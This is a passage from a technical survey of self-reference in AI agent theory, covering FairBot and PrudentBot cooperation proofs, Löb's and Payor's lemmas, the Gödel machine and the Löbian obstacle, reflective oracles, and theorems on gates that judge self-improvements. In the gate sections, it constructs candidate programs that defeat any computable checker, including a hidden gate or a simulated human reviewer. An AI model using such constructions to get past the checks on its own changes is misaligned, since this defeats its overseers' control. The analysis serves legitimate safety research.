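Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the two programs' code, PA proves

□B → A and □A → B.

Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA also proves

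□(A and B) → (□A and □B), and therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The agent with the spurious proof takes the $5 exactly when it can prove that it takes the $5, just as FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself exactly when it can prove that they cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the agent takes the $5 and the two FairBots cooperate, and only the payoffs make the first result bad and the second good.

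The loop can also produce mutual defection when a proof of defection leads a program to defect. The program CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* shows that two CUPODs with high enough limits on proof length defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more trusting than FairBot.

Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, but Duclaux and colleagues did so with a symmetry argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into CUPOD, and in their proof system it turns every proof into another of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, which makes their actions opposite. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

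Unlike a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, FairBot also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use other axioms, as Barasz and colleagues point out. A FairBot whose axioms include the false statement that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one whose axioms include the statement that PA is consistent, since both can carry out the proof above. But FairBot can't cooperate with an agent that plays chicken with the universe using the same axioms. A proof that the agent cooperates would also prove that it doesn't defect, and the agent would respond by defecting.

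FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare such a program to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and note that people don't infect their friends in return. Their PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

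PrudentBot checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot using PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA alone can't prove this about FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't rule out such a proof, because that would mean proving its own consistency.

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

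### Calculating the outcome without finding a proof

The actions of FairBot and PrudentBot depend only on whether certain statements about their opponents' actions are provable. For programs like these, a short calculation gives the outcome by assigning truth values level by level. At each level, □P ("P is provable") counts as true if P was true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □P is true there. The values eventually stop changing, and the final ones are correct.

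| agent and situation | level 0 | level 1 | level 2 | level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| agent choosing between $5 and $10 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
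| the same agent playing chicken | $10 | $5 | $10 | $10 |

In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because everything counts as provable at that level. "DefectBot cooperates" is false at level 0, so it isn't provable from level 1 on, and FairBot defects at all those levels. Barasz and colleagues checked the results in their paper with a computer program.

### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor leads to cooperation with a shorter proof, for agents that use a slightly different test:

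if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Its proof needs neither the diagonal lemma nor inner necessitation.

| | statement | reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | if x is true, so is any conditional that ends in x |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption of the lemma |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from line 4 |
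| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* takes x to be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Suppose that each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x. The lemma's assumption then follows from the members' code, so they all cooperate. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which introduced this approach, the proofs are roughly a third as long as those that use Löb's theorem.

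With no limit on proof length, the change of test doesn't affect what such a group does, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. Payor's lemma may be more useful for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Löb's theorem has no plausible counterpart for them, since someone can be confident that their belief about a statement is accurate while giving the statement a low probability. A version of Payor's lemma for probabilities is still only a possibility, according to the reference page *Payor's Lemma*. *Comparing Payor & Löb* also criticises cooperation based on Löb's theorem as fragile, because small differences in the strength of the agents' axioms can prevent it. This applies to PrudentBot, which can't cooperate with itself if it makes both its checks in PA, but not to two plain FairBots.

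### Limited proof length

A real agent can search only proofs up to some length. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols. The three facts about provability then have versions that track proof length. If P → Q has a proof of a symbols and P has one of b symbols, Q has a proof of about a + b symbols. If P has a proof of k symbols, PA can prove this in E(k) symbols, where E depends on how efficiently the proof system checks proofs.

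These extra lengths break the proof of Löb's theorem if every □ has the same limit k. Line 6 becomes "if ψ has a proof of k symbols, then P has a proof of more than k symbols". The assumption in line 7 covers only proofs of P up to k symbols, so it does not apply to the longer proof from line 6.

Critch solves this by giving ψ a lower limit than the agent's. His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about an agent with parameter k, whose limit on proof length is f(k):

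if ⊢ □p(k) → p(k) for all k, where □ covers proofs of at most f(k) symbols, then there is a threshold beyond which ⊢ p(k) for all k.

PA must prove the assumption for all k at once, not just for each k separately. The proof uses a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f. If ψ(k) has such a proof, then p(k) has a proof that is longer than g(k) but, for large k, shorter than f(k). The assumption then gives p(k), so PA proves ψ(k) for all large k in a single general proof.

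The last step requires a proof of ψ(k) within g(k) symbols for each particular k. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k in binary. The length therefore grows only with the logarithm of k, which is why the theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. The theorem also requires that the proof system can represent every computable function, write numbers in binary and use abbreviations.

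Let FairBotₖ search proofs of up to k symbols, so that f(k) = k. Critch expected E to be proportional to k in practical proof systems. If so, FairBotₖ easily meets the condition and cooperates with itself for all large enough k. He also proved that different programs of this kind, with different limits, cooperate with each other if each allows extra symbols for a longer opponent, because a proof about a program has to include its text.

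Duclaux and colleagues replaced Critch's assumption about E with a proof that, in their system, E(k) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem because k eventually exceeds (log₂ k)¹⁶, but only from about k = 3 × 10³² onwards, a length no computer could search or even store. The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound.

Agents that rely on the failure of another agent's search face a further problem, because a proof that the search fails can be longer than any proof the search covers. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. Such a proof would make it cooperate, so none exists and the program defects. PA can prove this by checking every possible proof of up to k symbols, but the resulting proof must have more than k symbols, or the program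 would have found it.

PrudentBot needs this kind of proof when it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Without a limit on proof length, it can use PA+1 for this check, but a bounded agent can only raise its limit. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both of its checks. For large limits, it either cooperates with itself or defects against itself, and nobody knows which. The answer depends on the length of the shortest PA proof that no PA proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this length is at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above 0, but whether about n symbols are enough is an open question. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for bounded agents with suitable parameters, and for PrudentBot the choice of parameters clearly matters.

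### What has run on a computer

Computers have checked much of this theory, but the agents are still mostly theoretical. *Löb's Theorem* contains several versions of the theorem in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one, a proof of about a hundred lines derives the theorem from the assumption that a quine exists.

Duclaux and colleagues formalised the bounded theory in Lean, another such language. Their work covers bounded Löb's theorem, FairBot's cooperation with itself and the match between FairBot and CUPOD. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 concern the polynomial limit on E. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself. The other nine depend on open questions like the one about PrudentBot.

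They also simulated populations of eight programs, in which a program becomes more common if it earns more than average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. The outcomes of two pairings among these programs are still unproven, so the simulations relied on an assumption about them. Under the opposite assumption, 96% of the populations reached full cooperation. The simulations took the outcomes of the other matches from the formal proofs, because running FairBot's search is impractical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 symbols. A good theorem prover might find a proof of cooperation without trying them all, but before defecting, FairBot must establish that no proof exists within its limit.

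Nobody has calculated how high the proof-search limit must be for two FairBots to cooperate. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*. He suggests starting with two specific agents and a theory weaker than PA, running the proof search, and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

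## Judging a change to one's own code

An agent that has its own code can edit it, but must then decide whether the edited version is better. Tests cover only some situations over a limited time, whereas a proof could cover everything the new version will ever do. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

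### The Gödel machine

The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) has a single lifetime, divided into time steps. Its memory holds a clock, the latest input from its environment, its latest output and its software. The initial software consists of a problem solver, which can be any existing program for acting in that environment, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine should maximise a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The utility function accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, which could otherwise be used to earn rewards.

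The proof searcher starts from six groups of axioms.

| axioms | what they describe |
|---|---|
| hardware | how each instruction changes the memory |
| reward | the value of each input and the cost of computing and acting |
| environment | how the environment may respond to outputs |
| uncertainty | arithmetic, probability theory and operations on strings |
| initial state | the contents of the memory at the start, including the software |
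| utility | the function that the machine should maximise |

The initial-state axioms describe software that contains those same axioms. The software can avoid circularity by including a method for producing its own text, as a quine does.

A rewrite takes four steps:

1. The searcher runs a short program called a proof technique, which builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what part of the memory currently contains, so it can't produce an invalid proof.
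2. The proof technique also writes a program called *switchprog*, which can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.
3. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a target theorem. This states that at some future time t, starting *switchprog* has higher utility than carrying on with the present software.
4. If enough time remains before t, the machine sets a "switch bit" to 1, waits until t has passed and hands control to *switchprog*.

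Some parts of the memory change while the machine reads them, such as the pointer to the current instruction. The machine doesn't record these.

The searcher works in phases and gives shorter proof techniques more time. In phase i, a technique with probability P gets up to 2ⁱ × P steps. If there are 10 possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has probability 10⁻²⁰, so the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as the technique would alone. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because this factor doesn't grow as tasks get harder. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

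### What the optimality claim is relative to

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the utility of not switching includes every alternative the searcher might still find. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than continuing to search.

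Schmidhuber's claim of global optimality compares the rewrite with continuing one particular search, not with all possible programs. If the searcher is slow, waiting for it is worth little, and even a mediocre rewrite can be globally optimal in this sense. The claim also depends on the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

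Some target theorems should be easy to prove. For example, to justify making a subroutine twice as fast, the machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher and doesn't have to calculate either. It may also delete its proof searcher if the best way to earn rewards is to repeat one simple action forever, and it may replace its utility function if the old one rates the replacement as better. But it ignores any change that it can't prove is an improvement, including those whose proofs are too long for its remaining time.

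### Why a machine can't simply trust its successor

Most useful rewrites leave a proof searcher in place, so the new version can rewrite itself again. To prove that such a rewrite is good, the machine has to prove something about changes it hasn't thought of yet. Let Good(b) be the statement that change b is good, and let □ now mean provability from the machine's axioms. The natural argument is:

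1. If the successor makes change b, it has proved Good(b), so □Good(b).
2. □Good(b) → Good(b).
3. Therefore every change that the successor makes is good.

By Löb's theorem, the machine can prove line 2 for a particular b only if it can already prove Good(b). So it would need a separate proof for every change the successor might make, which would leave little need for the successor's judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

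Schmidhuber asks what stops later self-changes from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, counting all later consequences. If the axioms are true, this rules out a bad first change. But Löb's theorem often prevents the machine from finding such a proof, so the machine is more likely to get stuck than to damage itself. The obstacle doesn't affect a successor that never rewrites itself again, or one whose later changes the machine can work out in advance.

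Those changes are hardest to work out when the successor is more capable than the machine that builds it. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, study how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. Kumar, in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, explains that an agent that trusts itself too little can't make even simple changes, while one that trusts itself too much reasons unsoundly about its successors.

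### Ways round the obstacle

A machine can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be some theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom scheme "whatever T₀ proves is true", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. A machine that reasons in T₃ can trust a successor that reasons in T₂, which can trust one that reasons in T₁, which can trust one that reasons in T₀. Each rewrite weakens the machine's axioms, and after three rewrites it cannot justify another in this way.

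A theory can't avoid this descent by including the principle that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every statement, including contradictions.

An agent can also trust its successors too freely without proving contradictions. Suppose it must eventually press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Today's version may leave the job to tomorrow's version if it can prove that some version will eventually press the button. Tomorrow's version will act only if it can prove the same thing, and today's version trusts that proof and does nothing. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the procrastination paradox and shows, in a model based on formal logic, that naive approaches either permit such reasoning or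 don't allow the agent to modify itself. A fixed deadline would prevent the paradox, because the last version before the deadline couldn't pass the job on.

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others used a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a system of probabilities can be almost exactly right about its own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this a partial way around the obstacle. No program can compute these probabilities, so a machine could use only approximations.

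### Attempts to build the machinery

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began to implement a Gödel machine. Steunebrink described the work in the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). His design has a Solver that works on tasks, a Searcher that looks for provably useful rewrites, and a Scheduler that divides time between them. The Searcher can read and modify all three.

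They run on Sleight, a system that compiles programs written in Scheme and lets them inspect and change the registers of the machine that runs them. Sleight divides a computation into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. By default, a process stops while another part of the system inspects it, but it can also keep running and inspect itself as it changes. A program can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash Sleight.

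Sleight has one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, instead of the endless tower of interpreters in 3-Lisp. To go up a level, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there. Steunebrink calls this a "reflective bungalow".

In 2013 he considered the problem of inspecting and modifying a running program solved, but the work on proofs was less advanced. He was still encoding the rules of the system inside a program that it runs, which corresponds to Schmidhuber's hardware axioms, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are usually designed for data that stay fixed, and a Gödel machine's data include the current state of its prover.

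Fallenstein and Kumar worked on the question of trust in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They built a copy of higher-order logic (HOL), which several proof-checking programs use, inside HOL itself. Their software proves, in the outer HOL, statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". These don't contradict Löb's theorem because outer HOL has an extra assumption.

Their method has two parts. The first is an earlier machine-checked proof, from *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, that inner HOL is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true in every model of its axioms. The second is a particular model in which inner statements mean the same as outer ones. For example, the software proves that the inner copy of the expression "the number after x" denotes the inner copy of that number. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in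 this model and therefore also outside it.

The model's existence depends on a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. Mathematicians often study such cardinals, but the standard axioms can't prove that they exist. Inner HOL doesn't include the assumption that one exists, so it can't justify trust in a third copy of HOL, and the descent from T₃ to T₀ reappears.

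To reduce this problem, Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, which allows a system that replaces itself to use this kind of reasoning more than once. The technique requires a much stronger assumption about infinite sets, that there is an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals, even if the system only has to decide on a small change to its code.

All of this runs in the theorem prover HOL4. It is a tool for verifying a self-modifying agent, not an agent itself. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation met difficulties earlier theory hadn't revealed, mainly because one HOL definition can apply to many types of object. The next goal was to build toy agents in HOL. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes a grant for follow-up work. Kumar's slides include an HOL formalisation of Botworld, a simulated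 world for studying self-modifying agents.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Practical systems usually judge changes with tests, automated reviewers or learned scores instead of proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call any such check a gate. A gate V takes the current agent p and a candidate q, and always halts with 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Each program also has a true score J, which may be impossible to compute. The gate is sound if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than p, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

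Rejecting everything is sound, and accepting everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 for any other program, including one that never halts. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, some candidate q works out its own text, runs the gate on p and q, and does the following:

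- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

The Python function `fix` can build this candidate for any gate that always halts. For simplicity, the gate in this example looks only at the candidate and accepts it if it has fewer than 200 characters:

```python
def gate(text):
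    return len(text) < 200

env = {'gate': gate}
exec(fix("a = 0 if gate(q) else 1\n"), env)
print(env['a'])
```

The candidate has 122 characters, so the gate accepts it and the result is 0. If we lower the limit to 100, the gate rejects it and the result is 1.

### How much of this is Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no always-halting program can decide any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For a fixed p, being better than p is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's. They think their explicit bad candidate adds something to Rice's theorem, but a standard textbook proof of that theorem uses the recursion theorem to build the same kind of program.

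They also see their result on search as going beyond Rice's theorem. A searcher receives p and the code of a program that generates proposals. It must return an improvement if the list contains one and otherwise report that there is none, but it doesn't have to judge every proposal. In their proof, the first proposal is a program q that outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 if not, and all the other proposals are p. If the searcher chooses q, then q is no better than p, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

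This result follows from the first theorem. To judge any candidate q, we could give the searcher a generator that proposes only q. The searcher would return q if q is an improvement and report failure otherwise, so it would be a sound and complete gate. The search problem is therefore no easier than judging candidates one at a time.

### Randomised and hidden gates

The theorem also rules out a gate that tosses coins, if the gate always halts and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. For each pair of programs, the possible sequences of coin tosses form a finite tree, so an ordinary program can go through them all and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. If this program accepts when that probability is at least ½, it is a sound and complete gate without randomness, which can't exist.

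Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. An attacker may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. If the gate has a memory, then for every state of its memory some candidate defeats the gate.

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure that always halts. But if a computer could simulate a person, as Lloyd assumes, then a person who always answers by a deadline is also a computable gate, perhaps with some randomness. So some candidate would defeat that person too, although nobody knows how to build it.

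### Gates that require proofs

A gate that decides whether to replace program p with program q can be sound if it accepts q only with a valid proof that q is better than p. The Gödel machine is the best-known example. Moser and colleagues show that every such gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the pairs p and q that the gate could accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list all the pairs in which q really is better than p, because it would have to list every p that scores 0, including programs that run forever without provably doing so. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, a program could add them to the first list and so list every real improvement.

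The proof depends on agents whose failure is hard to establish. If the axioms prove that the current agent scores 0, a proof-based gate can accept every improvement on that agent. Any better candidate outputs 1 after finitely many steps, and a record of those steps proves that it is better. Most realistic scores measure performance over many situations, and improvements in them have no such simple proof.

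### Fixed budgets and falling scores

A gate can be both sound and complete for a score with a time limit. Let the bounded score be 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the searcher generates at most B proposals, with a fixed time limit for each, it can run each proposal for up to T steps and return the first that scores higher than p. The search always halts, and it finds an improvement in the bounded score if the proposals include one.

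The earlier candidate can no longer defeat the searcher. It would have to run the searcher inside itself, but the searcher runs candidates for up to T steps and so takes more than T steps itself. The candidate therefore exceeds its limit of T steps and scores 0. T doesn't have to be a constant, as long as the searcher can compute it in advance.

The method also works for agents that interact with an environment if there are finitely many actions and observations, the number of rounds is fixed, each action has a time limit, and the rewards and probabilities are computable fractions. But it may be far too slow. With 10 possible observations per round and 20 rounds, the searcher may have to examine 10²⁰ histories for each candidate.

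Even with a fixed budget, repeated updates can make an agent worse. Suppose the true score is the number of tasks an agent eventually gets right, and the bounded score is the number it gets right within T steps. In the following chain of updates for 10 tasks, each update makes one slow correct answer fast and another slow correct answer wrong.

| update | fast and right | slow and right | wrong | bounded score | true score |
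|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly measures a rise in the bounded score every time, and none of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Rejecting updates that break a task the agent used to pass wouldn't help, because the gate has always counted the slow answers as failures. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating the agent with a larger budget, which reveals the loss if the budget is large enough to include the slow answers. If slow answers are useless in practice, though, the bounded score is the better measure and the agent has improved.

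Moser and colleagues used Lean to check their theorems on gates, search and fixed budgets. The results on coin tosses and falling scores have only conventional written proofs, but both proofs are short.

### A self-revising program built from the recursion theorem

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to design a program that simulates itself for up to T steps, evaluates what it did and revises its text. Let rev be a program that does this to any text x, and suppose that it always halts. They apply Rogers's form of the theorem and get a program ω with

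⟦ω⟧(d) = ⟦⟦rev⟧(ω)⟧(d) for every d.

Under the equation, ω behaves exactly like its revised version, so the revision isn't an improvement by any score that depends only on behaviour, although the equation has been interpreted to mean that ω evaluates and revises itself.

Kleene's form gives the program they describe. Let p ignore d and return ⟦rev⟧(q). Then p\* outputs a revised version of its own text, and another program can run that version to get the next one. Zhang and colleagues keep the self-reference intact by having each revision also rebuild the program's stored description of itself, which avoids the mismatch between code and description in a hand-edited quine. The construction works for any rev, including one that only adds a blank line, so the theorem doesn't show that later versions are better.

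Several of their other claims depend on definitions they add. Their completeness theorem states that a self-revising program can reach every possible source code. Under their definitions, however, each version determines the next, so a program has only one sequence of successors. If its rev returns every text unchanged, the program never changes. The proof replaces the program's method of revision with one that lists texts in order, and later with one that outputs the desired text. It therefore proves only the much weaker claim that someone who can choose the method of revision can turn the program into anything.

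They conclude from this theorem that no safety rule inside a program can be permanent, and that only something outside the program can enforce such a rule. This conclusion has the same gap, because if the revision method never edits the rule or itself, every successor keeps both. External enforcement is still a sensible precaution, since a programmer may not know what a complicated revision method will do.

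Zhang and colleagues also argue that a program able to make any edit to its own text must contain a description of itself and a mechanism that expands it. Such a program can make the empty edit, which outputs its whole text, but no finite program can contain a literal copy of itself as a smaller part. Their argument excludes programs that get their text from outside, including through a hardware instruction for reading one's own code. Most programs can read their own file or memory, and the Gödel machine reads its code from memory, so the argument doesn't show that they need such a description.

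Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI's self-improvement continues if its self-modelling reaches a critical level and breaks down otherwise. They base this on an analogy with von Neumann's critical size for machines that build other machines. The recursion theorem doesn't imply such a threshold, since even a few lines of Python can revise themselves. Zhang and colleagues also say that having the right architecture doesn't guarantee better performance.

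Finally, they prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, but only after replacing its main parts. They replace the evaluation with a checker for target theorems and the revision with Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and they add his axioms and utility function. The result is a Gödel machine whose run is divided into stages of T steps. Because it accepts the same proofs as Schmidhuber's machine, it has the same optimality guarantee and the same Löbian obstacle. The original program, which evaluates itself on its first T steps, has no such guarantee, and its successive revisions can lower the true score, as in the chain of ten tasks.

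## Self-predictions that remain true after they are made

The contrary program can make any forecast of 0 or 1 wrong by returning the other value. A probability forecast is harder to make wrong, because a program that reacts to it may return 1 with exactly the predicted probability. Economists made this point about public forecasts roughly sixty years before anyone developed it into a theory of programs that predict themselves.

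### Forecasts that people react to

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether an economist can publish a correct forecast if the people it concerns change their plans on reading it. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked this about election forecasts. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct forecast exists, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the published figure.

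Suppose a candidate gets 0.8 − 0.4x of the vote when a pollster publishes a predicted share of x, because some supporters stay at home when they expect an easy win. As with the traffic forecast, only one prediction is still correct after it is published, in this case 57.1%.

To find the correct figure, the pollster has to know how voters react, and the theorem doesn't supply this. Votes are counted in whole numbers, so the result moves in small steps instead of continuously. With a million voters the steps hardly matter, but a sudden drop can leave the pollster without a correct figure. Suppose the candidate loses a further 10 percentage points if the published share is 55% or more, because donors think the campaign no longer needs them. Then any published figure below 55% is too low, and any figure of 55% or more is too high.

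In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied an economy of people who trade under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* concludes that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions affect them. Its standard of accuracy is outcome indistinguishability, which forecasts meet if a given collection of tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

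Such a standard can be easier to meet, as the road example shows. The road is certain to jam if the traffic service announces a jam probability below ½ and certain to stay clear otherwise, so no single announcement is right. But if the service announces 0.49 or 0.51 at random each morning, the road jams on about half the mornings. These announcements pass a test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 as practically equal, but fail a sharper test that separates them, because the road jams every time the service announces 0.49.

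### An oracle that can answer questions about its users

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's queries at once, even if no program could compute the answers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that query it.

Let a machine be a program that can toss coins with any rational probability of heads and can query the oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. O is reflective if it meets these conditions for every query:

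- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer 1 with any probability x. Answers to separate queries are independent, even when a machine repeats the same query, so the values of x for all queries describe the oracle completely.

The liar machine M uses the recursion theorem to get its own text, queries O(M, ½) and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above ½, 1 − x would be below ½, so the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, making x = 0, a contradiction. If x were below ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, making x = 1, also a contradiction. So x = ½, and M returns 1 with probability exactly ½, in which case the definition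 allows the oracle to answer at random.

Now suppose the machine returns 1 with probability 0.3 after the answer 1, and with probability 0.9 after the answer 0. Overall it returns 1 with probability

0.3x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.6x.

By the same reasoning, the probability that the machine outputs 1 must equal the threshold ½, so x = ⅔. Here x describes the oracle's answers, not the machine's output. Changing the threshold in the machine's query changes both x and the probability that the machine outputs 1.

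| threshold | oracle answers 1 with probability | machine returns 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |

For thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, the oracle's random answers keep the machine exactly at the threshold. Outside that range the machine can't reach the threshold, so the oracle's answer is certain.

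A machine can't make the oracle's answers wrong by repeating a query to check whether they are random. Suppose a machine M queries O(M, ½) twice and returns 1 only when both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². The oracle's answers are consistent when this probability equals ½, so x is 1 − √½, or about 0.29.

The oracle has to answer threshold questions rather than report M's exact probability of returning 1. If it reported the exact probability, M could return 1 when the reported number is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No report would then be correct, just as no announcement is correct for the road.

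### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by applying Kakutani's theorem to a space of candidate answers. Each candidate consists of two infinite tables of numbers between 0 and 1, so the space is compact and convex. The first table gives, for every machine M and threshold p, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for every machine, a proposed value for the probability that the machine returns 1.

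From any pair of tables, the proof produces a set of permitted new pairs. The new oracle table must contain 1 where the old value of M is above p and 0 where it is below p, and it may contain any number from 0 to 1 where the two are equal. The new value of a machine depends on its first step:

- If the first step is an ordinary computation, the new value is the old value of the machine in its next state.
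- If it is a coin toss, the new value is the average of the old values of the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- If it is a query, the new value is the same kind of average, with weights from the old oracle table.
- If the machine halts with 0 or 1, the new value is that output.

Kakutani's theorem requires each set of permitted pairs to be non-empty and convex. Letting the oracle answer at random makes these sets convex. If it had to give a definite answer, the set at a tie would contain only 0 and 1. The theorem also requires a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their permitted updates both converge, the limit of the updates is a permitted update of the limit of the pairs. The jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold meets this requirement because every value in between is permitted there. The space has infinitely many dimensions,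 so the proof uses Ky Fan's extension of the theorem. In a comment on Benya Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), Cole Wyeth notes that the closed-graph condition is enough here because the space has countably many dimensions.

A fixed point is a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted updates. At a fixed point, following a machine step by step shows that the machine's value is the true probability that it returns 1, so the oracle table is reflective.

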